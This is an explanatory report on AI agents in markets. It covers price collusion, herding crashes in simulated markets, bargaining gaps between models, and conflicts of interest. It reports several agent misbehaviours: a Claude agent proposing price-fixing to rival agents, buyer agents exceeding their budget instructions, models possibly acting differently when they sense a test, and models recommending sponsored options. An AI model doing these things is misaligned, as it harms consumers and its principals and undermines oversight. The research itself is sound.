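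Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, gives a more recent example. Several agents each manage a vending machine in the same place for a simulated year, and can email one another. In February 2026 the company reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors, and that they agreed and raised theirs. Andon Labs had not told the agents to fix prices, but had told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance.

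This was an open agreement in plain English rather than tacit collusion. Anyone with access to the emails could have caught it, but not everyone could spot a price trigger hidden in a table of numbers. The example is an anecdote from a game, so it does not show how often such agreements form or last.

### Would trading firms' agents behave this way?

The Q-learning results depend on very long training. Dou and colleagues counted a run as finished only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row. Reaching that point took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one decision a second during New York trading hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years.

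A firm could train its agents in a simulator instead, but the simulator would have to contain realistic rivals. Yang (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether anyone trains agents for that long, whether there would be enough data, and whether the results would hold when market conditions keep changing. Yang also questioned whether the agents had learned the principles that their behaviour resembles. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel made a similar case about the pricing agents in 2022. After examining how Calvano's algorithm works, they saw no immediate reason for alarm.

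The length of training is a weaker reason to doubt that language models could collude, as the experiment with GPT-4 shows. It also doesn't rule out collusion by algorithms that learn faster than those that use a table. A table treats every combination of price and value as a separate case, so the agent can't apply what it learns at a price of $53.00 to a price of $53.10. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalise from one case to similar ones.

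Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested such learners in a simulated market based on data for ten American shares and compared them with ideal traders who understood perfectly how prices form. The agents found the right general strategy, buying more when public information pointed to higher returns and less when they were large enough to move the price. Their trading also made the market more efficient and liquid.

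But when many agents traded together, each agent's experiments moved prices at random, which made it harder for the others to learn. As competition grew, the agents increased their positions too much, and profits, efficiency and liquidity all ended up below the ideal benchmark.

This experiment can't show whether deep learners collude, because Gufler and colleagues deliberately hid past trades from the agents. It does suggest that "artificial stupidity" doesn't apply generally. Noise made the Q-learning speculators too cautious, which raised their profits, but it made deep learners with many competitors too bold, which lowered theirs. Poor learning can therefore help or hurt the other investors, depending on the algorithm and the market.

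Goldstein is more confident in the results, which he considers quite credible as a guide to real markets. Economists who experiment on people worry that behaviour in a laboratory may not match behaviour outside it. He argues that this is unlikely to be a problem with algorithms, because "they do not know the difference between the two".

He is right that a Q-learning agent can't behave better because somebody is watching. But the laboratory also has to resemble the market, because Dou and colleagues' results changed with the conditions they simulated. Collusion took a different form when noise rose, and it disappeared from the low-noise market when the agents lost one item of memory. They call their paper a qualitative proof of concept and acknowledge that the trading algorithms in use may not rely only on Q-learning. Language-model agents may also behave differently when watched, since they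 sometimes remark in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

Field data could settle the matter, but Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Without it, collusion would be hard to recognise, because even speculators who compete fully hold back some orders to avoid moving the price. A researcher who saw a few informed firms trading cautiously could not tell from that alone whether their agents had learned to collude.

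## Could trading agents built on language models cause a crash?

Trading agents built on language models can cause a crash in a simulated market for one company's shares. When a few hundred agents read the same false headline, they sell within minutes of one another, faster than buyers can absorb the shares. A crash across the whole market would take far more agents, and professional investors still use AI mainly for research and other low-risk work.

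### How many people use these agents

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by late September. That is only about one customer in 200. Some of the accounts may be idle. An agent can spend only the money its owner has moved into the separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

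Professional investors have been slower to adopt agents. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that they were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious reason to want this to be true, though they also know how their firms work.

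Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Robinhood opened its platform to agents seven months later.

### Why similar agents sell together

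Suppose a thousand people own shares in a company and a worrying headline appears. Some miss it, some doubt it, and those who sell do so over hours or days. If they all leave the decision to agents built on the same few models, more of the agents will reach the same conclusion at about the same time. This is the danger of model monoculture, where many agents share a few underlying models.

Robinhood's ready-made agents offer a choice of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of 2026, so many customers will probably choose it. People who build their own agents often copy a published design, and these designs are also similar to one another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 of them and found that 14 take news as an input.

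Wang and Saxena also cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the standard formula for averaging forecasts, *n* forecasters are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones if the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 when ρ is about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical errors. One trader's needless sale can be matched by another's needless purchase if their errors are unrelated. But traders with errors this similar make most of their needless sales at the same time, so somebody else has to buy.

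### What three models did with 300 shares

Wang and Saxena tested how alike the models are by giving the same decisions to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares in a large company and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied whether the position had already lost money and how much the price had changed over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. In half the cases, they added an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model made 324 decisions.

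DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. The sell orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. DeepSeek and Luna, the two models tested with other bad news, responded in much the same way when the report was about a chief executive's resignation or a poor profit forecast instead of an investigation.

Without a headline, the models reacted differently to price changes. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

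The researchers also showed the models four false reports that had moved real markets between 2000 and 2023. All three models sold everything on a false press release from 2000, which had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. On two of the others, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini's results suggest that a model can seem to be judging a report when it is only remembering the incident. When Gemini saw one of the reports in its original wording, it sold in 28% of cases and recognised the incident in most of the rest. When the researchers changed the wording slightly, it sold in 96%.

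### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then built a market for one stock with a constant true value of $100 a share, and ran it second by second for an hour. Each agent managed 300 shares for one private investor. It made a decision every four minutes, roughly as long as a published design called TradingAgents needed to make one, and bought or sold as often as the real model had in a similar situation. When an agent sold, it sold its whole position in one order.

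Value traders took the other side of the market, buying when the price was below $100 and selling when it was above. They bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. If everyone else sells *S* shares a second, the price should fall until it is about *S*/80 dollars below $100, when purchases match sales.

The researchers tested three shocks, first without agents and then with up to 800. The first was a false report of an investigation. The second was a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50 according to the formula. The third was a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, meant to resemble the 2010 crash, which should lower the price by about $9.20. The table shows the deepest price fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs, with 400 agents in every row except the top one.

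| Model behind the agents | False headline | Sale over ten minutes | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Wang and Saxena, who count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash, found that the headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used. Tripling the number of agents took crashes from rare to certain, so a market can look safe until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

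The formula accounts for most of the simulated fall. If 400 agents hold 120,000 shares and 14 in 15 of them see the headline, they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. That should lower the price by about $5.80. The actual fall in the simulation was deeper, probably because some orders bunched by chance. If the same agents had spread their sales over an hour, the price would have fallen by only about 40 cents.

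The investors who owned the 400 agents were 5.2% worse off on average than if they had held their shares. For the saver, with 300 shares worth $100 each, that is $1,560. The value traders who bought from her agent gained when the price recovered, much as buyers did in 2010. Her agent sold to protect her, and she would have been fine if the other agents had not done the same.

The agents also sold too cheaply when bad news was true. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who kept their shares.

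In the 2010-sized crash, the DeepSeek agents made the fall worse by selling after it had begun. When they decided every minute instead of every four, the fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because they started selling earlier, while the original sale was still under way. Luna agents ignored price changes, so they had no effect on this crash.

### Why the exchange did not pause trading

After 2010, American exchanges adopted a circuit breaker that automatically pauses trading in an individual share when its price moves too far too fast. For large companies, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market, and the headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

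The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. If a share's price stays at $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four, its five-minute average is $96.80. The limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without reaching it.

In the faster, 2010-sized crash, the rule did pause trading, about twice per run. This reduced the damage, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Controls that acted on the agents worked better, and simple limits outside the language model removed nearly all of the agents' effect on the price. Stop-loss orders were disastrous. When they were set to trigger at a 3% loss, each wave of sales set off more stops, and the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

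### How much depends on the assumptions

The models did choose to sell nearly everything when they saw the headline, but a careful program would divide a large sale into smaller orders. When each of 200 agents split its sale into four orders over the four minutes, the headline never caused a crash, whereas single orders led to a crash in about 90% of runs. With 400 agents, every run crashed even with split orders. These results fit the formula, which predicts a fall of only about $2.90 for 200 agents, so a crash requires some orders to bunch together by chance. For 400 agents, it predicts a fall of more than 5% without any bunching.

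Timing matters more. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Real agents' decisions may be even more spread out. Many Robinhood customers may have their agents check the market once a day, and if they choose different times, a morning headline will lead to sales throughout the day. If most of them accept the same suggested time, their orders could arrive even closer together than in the simulation.

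The agents in the experiment also had to answer immediately, without being able to look for a second source or ask their owner. Selling would be slower if customers had to approve each trade. Luna's replies to two of the old hoaxes show that a model can identify the need for confirmation, but Luna still sold in response to the invented investigation in most cases.

Some assumptions make the simulated market safer than a real one. The value traders know the share is worth exactly $100 and never stop buying, whereas many buyers withdrew in 2010. With half as many value traders, the 2010-sized crash reached 18.4% with no agents and 31.6% with 400.

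It is also unclear how other investors would react to a false headline. In the simulation they almost ignore it, so the agents cause nearly all of the fall. In reality, people and older programs might sell too, as they did with Emulex long before language models existed, or somebody might expose the headline as false before most agents had acted on it. In either case, the agents would contribute less to the fall.

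The biggest limitation is scale. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold a total of $12 million of stock, which is a lot for a thinly traded share but changes hands within a minute or so in the largest American companies. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's accounts for agents, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and use the same model. If all 150,000 accounts held $30,000 each, the total would be about $4.5 billion, close to the value of the futures that the fund company sold in 2010. Most customers probably give their agents much less than $30,000. A crash in one small company's shares is therefore much more plausible at present than a crash of the whole market, and a simulation with only one share cannot show whether the first would lead to the second.

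The results for the headline are also more reliable than those for falling prices. They hardly changed when Luna made fresh decisions during the simulation instead of following its earlier pattern. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400. The price results rest on nine answers per model in each situation, and a different nine could have changed the outcome in some situations. When Wang and Saxena redrew the answers at random, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The 17.3% figure for DeepSeek varied much less, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

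### Would a mix of models or instructions help?

Using different models helps only if they react differently to the same event. When the agents were divided among Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, the headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400, because all three models usually sell on such news. The mixture helped in the 2010-sized crash, which reached 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when all the agents used DeepSeek, because a third of the agents in the mixture ignored falling prices.

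More capable models may not make trading more varied. According to Wang and Saxena, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary. The traders mispriced the asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. This is plausible, because two analysts who are both good at following an argument will make the same mistake if the argument is convincing but wrong.

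Instructions can make agents built on the same model trade differently. In Alejandro Lopez-Lira's simulated markets (2025), language models trade against one another as value investors, momentum traders, market makers and so on, and they largely stick to the strategy in their instructions. Wang and Saxena tested this kind of variety by describing the investor in five ways, including a cautious retiree, a day trader and a saver who buys and holds. With these descriptions, DeepSeek sold on the headline in 67% of cases instead of 100%, and 200 of its agents crashed the market in 4% of runs, though 400 agents still crashed it in every run.

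The variety also meant that some Luna agents had instructions to follow momentum, so they sold when prices fell, which Luna had never done before. With 400 of them, the ten-minute sale led to a crash in every run, though it never had when all the agents had the same neutral instructions. So even if a provider chooses a steady model, the instructions its customers write can make the market unstable.

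### When AI investors are steadier

Investors can start a panic by rushing to withdraw their money from a fund, as well as by selling shares, and language models have done rather well when faced with this withdrawal decision. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), 50 investors each own one share of a fund. Twenty never withdraw, and AI agents decide for the other 30 whether to withdraw now or wait.

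Suppose each share is worth $100 today. To pay one investor $100, the fund has to sell $125 of assets, because it sells in a hurry, and those who stay bear the extra cost. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays receives

$200 × θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how healthy the fund's investments are. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets $120 if nobody leaves but only about $79 if the other 29 all do. It pays to stay if others stay and to leave if others leave. Below θ = 0.5 leaving is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is always better. In between, a healthy fund can suffer a run only because its investors expect one.

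Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning agents, which had 500,000 practice rounds, with agents running on the language model DeepSeek R1, which had none but could read the rules. When everyone knew θ, the Q-learning agents all left when it was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model agents split, even though they had the same model and instructions, with the model's randomness set to zero. At θ = 0.55, some stayed, expecting the others to stay too because everyone would gain from it, while others assumed the worst and left.

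The order changed when the fund could fail. It then paid investors who stayed the full amount with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff the same. The language-model agents correctly treated this version as equivalent to the original. The Q-learning agents started leaving when they should have stayed, because a few total losses during training led them to stop trying that option. Dou and colleagues' speculators became too cautious in the same way, but their mistake raised their profits, whereas here it causes a run.

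The language models also did better when each agent received only a rough private estimate of θ. They mostly left the fund when their estimate was below a common threshold, close to the one theory predicts. The paper's formula puts the predicted threshold at about 0.57, so even these agents sometimes abandon a fund worth keeping. The Q-learning agents left more often than they should have, though not all at once.

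In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, called language models the safer choice for stability but less predictable as a group. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the agents' task was unusually easy. Their instructions contained the exact formula for their payoff, and they made one decision without seeing any news or watching anyone else leave. In Wang and Saxena's market, the agents had no formula for the share's value, and a frightening headline gave them all the same reason to sell. Copies of one model can disagree when the best choice depends on guessing what others will do, but they have much less reason to disagree when the news seems to make the best choice obvious.

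### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England has moved from monitoring this risk to testing it. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank and another regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected that description on 1 April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running scenario analyses and simulations, with a focus on herding.

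Breeden went further in June in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal. She said that agents that respond the same way to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She also doubted that a person could realistically oversee every action an agent takes. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

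Hall's tone has also changed. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, he asked whether AI could harm financial stability, and in 2025 he was reassuring about the present. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month also considered what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

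These warnings concern what could happen if agents become common, so they don't contradict the Bank's earlier view that the risk was not yet systemic. The experiments have tested Hall's point about liquidity least. In Wang and Saxena's market, only the sellers use language models, and the buyers never leave. If market makers also relied on similar agents, a headline that made investors sell could lead market makers to cancel their offers to buy in the same few minutes.

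## What happens when one side of a bargain has the better agent?

When AI agents bargained in experiments, the side with the weaker agent usually got a worse price. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more in one study and about 12% more in another, and may not have noticed. Some agents also made mistakes that cost far more than poor haggling, such as agreeing to a price well above the buyer's budget.

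### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and results that can open up when people differ in whether they have agents, how good their agents are, or how many they have.

Availability means that a person can get an agent and use it. An agent may be on sale in her country but cost too much or work badly in her language. Access to a language model isn't enough, because an agent also needs software that connects it to other systems and somebody who can set it up.

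An agent's quality covers its reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive agent may haggle well but do badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most for inequality.

Quantity is how many agents a person or firm can run. A company with a thousand agents can approach every supplier at once, while a customer with one agent has to approach them one at a time. Extra agents can add much less if they are all alike, because they duplicate one another's work.

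Sharp and colleagues argue that these gaps differ from earlier technological divides because agents are delegates that bargain for a person, not tools like spreadsheets that help a person bargain. One person can therefore direct many agents like a workforce, and a contest between two people can become a contest between their agents. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because rich people have always hired delegates such as lawyers and brokers. However, a firm can run a thousand copies of its best agent, which it can't do with its best lawyer.

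People with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so they are more exposed when those agents perform poorly or stop working. When an agent fails, a wealthy investor can phone his broker, but a small saver may have no one else to ask for help.

### Haggling over cars, phones and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better agent is worth. They had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, which another model had estimated. The buyer opened, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself, with five different budgets for the buyer.

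The researchers then compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest hagglers, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. The table covers the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Drop in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.1% | 7.6% |
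| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The last column measures the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the seller earning less. The seller's loss of profit is much larger in percentage terms. A Toyota Camry on their list has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. DeepSeek-R1 gave a copy of itself an average discount of 6.1%, which would leave a profit of about $3,750 on the Camry. GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 an average discount of 17.35%, which would leave about $715.

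The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. One possible reason is that a weak buyer usually pays no more than the retail price, while a weak seller can be pushed down to cost.

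OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller and didn't make the most money. GPT-4.1 conceded slightly more on price, sold more often, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

### Agents that ignore the budget

The buyer agents had instructions to reject any price above their budget. The smaller Qwen model broke this rule in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. Stronger negotiators were not always better at staying within budget, as o3 overspent in 2.7% of negotiations and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4%. No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so this risk falls on people with less to spend.

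A single failure of this kind can outweigh years of slightly worse prices. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually costs about $1,000, but whose agent agreed to $900.

When buyers had plenty of money, their agents tended to accept the first price within the budget, and the average discount was nearly nine points smaller with the most generous budget than with the tightest. Some agents told the seller their budget early and paid more than the retail price. A customer might therefore do better by understating her budget to her agent, much as Kolumbus and Nisan's firms gained by lying to their own agents.

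These agents closed deals without asking anyone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticises such studies for leaving out how much control users keep. A buyer who had to approve each purchase could have refused the $900 iPhone, but she would have been much less likely to spot a price that was 2% too high.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

The car and house sales in that study weren't real, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods, which the company ran in December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement.

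The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People carried out the deals from only one version, an all-Opus one, by bringing in their belongings and exchanging them. The agents in that version had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

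An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so these estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

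In a survey afterwards, participants saw their results from all four versions without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

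With only 28 people, the ranking could easily have missed a modest preference for the better agent's results. The fairness ratings are more convincing, because someone who pays $22 for a lamp can't know that another agent would have got it for $20. Outside an experiment, she would see only one result and be even less likely to notice.

### What a weaker agent costs in a year

Suppose the saver's agent runs on Haiku and buys one second-hand item a week at about the average price in Anthropic's market. It would pay an estimated $2.45 too much each time, about 12% of the price, or $127 a year. Anthropic's statistics imply a 95% range of roughly $0.50 to $4.40 an item, or about $25 to $230 a year.

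At the central estimate, a better agent is worth buying only if it costs less than about $10.60 a month extra. It is worth more if she also buys the Camry. Buyers using GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0% from a DeepSeek-R1 seller, compared with 6.1% for buyers using DeepSeek-R1, a difference of about $840 on that car. If everyone pays the same price for the better agent, it is worth most to the people who spend most. Someone with little to spend may be right to keep the cheap agent and accept worse prices.

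These sums apply only to things people bargain over. Practical Ecommerce points out that most online purchases have a fixed price, so for now most of her shopping would cost the same with either agent.

### Do better instructions help?

In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

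In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for their own buying and selling agents, and compared the results with bargaining between people. The agents' results varied at least as much. Who had written the instructions often mattered more than what information or code the agents shared. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict how well they did, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators.

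*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". According to notes on a talk about the paper, participants bargained over cars. Poor instructions mostly set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and the overall goal.

The two findings may be compatible. Anthropic compared aggressive instructions with gentler ones, which differ mainly in tone. It also based each agent's instructions on a short interview, which may have reduced the differences between people who are good at writing instructions and people who are not. If Imas and colleagues are right, giving everyone the same model would still leave some people with much worse deals than others.

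### Why the fastest offer wins

An agent also has to choose whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing. A customer who valued a meal at $40 and paid $20 for it gained $20 if the restaurant met every requirement and lost $20 otherwise.

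When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. But more search results made their choices worse. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

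Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A mediocre restaurant with a quick agent could therefore take customers from a better one. This resembles the races on stock exchanges, but an exchange has to process messages in order, whereas a customer's agent could wait for a few more offers.

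### Price wars and dishonest sellers

Agents can also harm the sellers they work for. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for a year. Each unit cost a firm $1, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash set the prices, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 13 of the 15 firms in three runs went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, ten did. The survivors then charged customers about $3.50. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed and the price settled at $1.94.

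This is the opposite of the collusion that other researchers found among pricing agents. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because it takes 5% of each firm's cash every day, leaving them little to survive a price war. Karten and colleagues also told firms never to sell below cost. This helped when customers compared few prices, but when customers could see all five, more than 65% of firms still failed, even if every firm had the instruction.

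In a second simulation, 12 agents bought used cars from 12 sellers. One dishonest person controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and described poor cars as better ones. When a seller's approval rating fell below 30%, he replaced it with a new identity that started at 80%. The advantage here is in the number of agents, which makes it easy to abandon a bad reputation. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000.

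Most buyers avoided the fraud. The dishonest sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they made up a quarter of the market, and 10% to 17% when they made up three quarters. When half the sellers were dishonest, buyers using Gemini still lost a lot of money on average. Telling these buyers to check each car's price and the seller's reputation against the description cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30%, and the buyers came close to breaking even.

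### People who never bargained before

Many people don't bargain, and for them even a weak agent may be an improvement. In the deals that Zhu and colleagues compared, the worst buyer still got 3% off the retail price from a strong seller. Someone who would otherwise have paid full price comes out ahead, as long as her agent stays within its budget and sellers don't raise list prices because they expect haggling. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary users help that now goes mainly to the wealthy, such as the services of brokers and lawyers. An agent could compare prices or challenge an unfair charge that its owner has no time to dispute.

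Whether this happens depends partly on where people can use their agents. Amazon and other platforms restrict automated access in their terms, and Pattison and colleagues report that many websites block users' agents along with malicious bots. A shopper whose agent can't access a shop has to buy without an agent or rely on the shop's own assistant, if it has one.

Better models should also reduce some of these losses. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer models have replaced the others that Zhu and colleagues tested, the leading companies' models in the Microsoft study, the three in the price war and Opus 4.5. The exact rates of overspending and bad choices are therefore out of date, and the cheap agents of 2026 may rarely make such mistakes. Training a cheap agent for a particular job can also improve it. Karten and colleagues trained a small model on their two markets, and it then scored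 higher on their measure of market health than every larger model they tested, although it had the advantage of practice.

The gap in prices is less certain to close. A buyer's result depends on how her agent compares with the seller's, so she gains nothing from a better model if the seller's improves by as much. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were released within weeks of each other, and the difference between them still amounted to 12% of the price. But a seller won't go below its minimum and a buyer shouldn't go above her maximum, so even a far better agent can gain little when those limits are close together.

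## Can an agent work against the person who relies on it?

Yes, even when the software isn't malfunctioning. The company that supplies an agent usually writes its instructions, and may earn more when the customer does worse. In experiments, most language models recommended a much more expensive sponsored flight after only a hint from the provider, and few shoppers noticed when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored books. It is less clear how much money people lose this way in practice.

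### The gap between two goals

Suppose the saver asks her brokerage's agent to choose a fund. An AI company trained the model behind the agent, and the brokerage wrote the agent's system prompt, standing instructions that customers normally can't see. The brokerage also earns commission on some funds. The saver is therefore relying on an agent whose goal she didn't set.

Agency cost is the gap between what an agent pursues and what is good for its principal. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes it as

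D = U − W

where U is an outcome's score on the agent's objective and W is its value to the principal, measured on the same scale.

A conflict of interest hurts the saver only when it is large enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose fund A would earn her $500 in a year, while fund B would earn her $440 and pay the brokerage a $100 commission. An agent that counts her earnings and the commission equally scores A at $500 and B at $540, so it picks B, and she earns $60 less than she would have from A. If the commission were only $50, B would score $490, so the agent would pick A and she would lose nothing.

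When one agent delegates to another, Perrier adds up the gaps that each step introduces. If the brokerage's agent hands the search to a second agent that also considers its own fees, the final choice reflects both the brokerage's commission and the second agent's fees.

Some designs leave the user out of the objective. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) looks for a way to place adverts in chatbot answers to maximise "social welfare", which it defines as the advertisers' gains plus the platform's. The adverts should fit the conversation and not mislead, but the sum doesn't include the user's gain or loss.

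### How Schwab's automated adviser held cash

A program that doesn't learn can have the same conflict. Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, runs a robo-adviser, an automated service that chooses and manages clients' investments. The service keeps part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

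From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. It also advertised that the service had no advisory or hidden fees. But its own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

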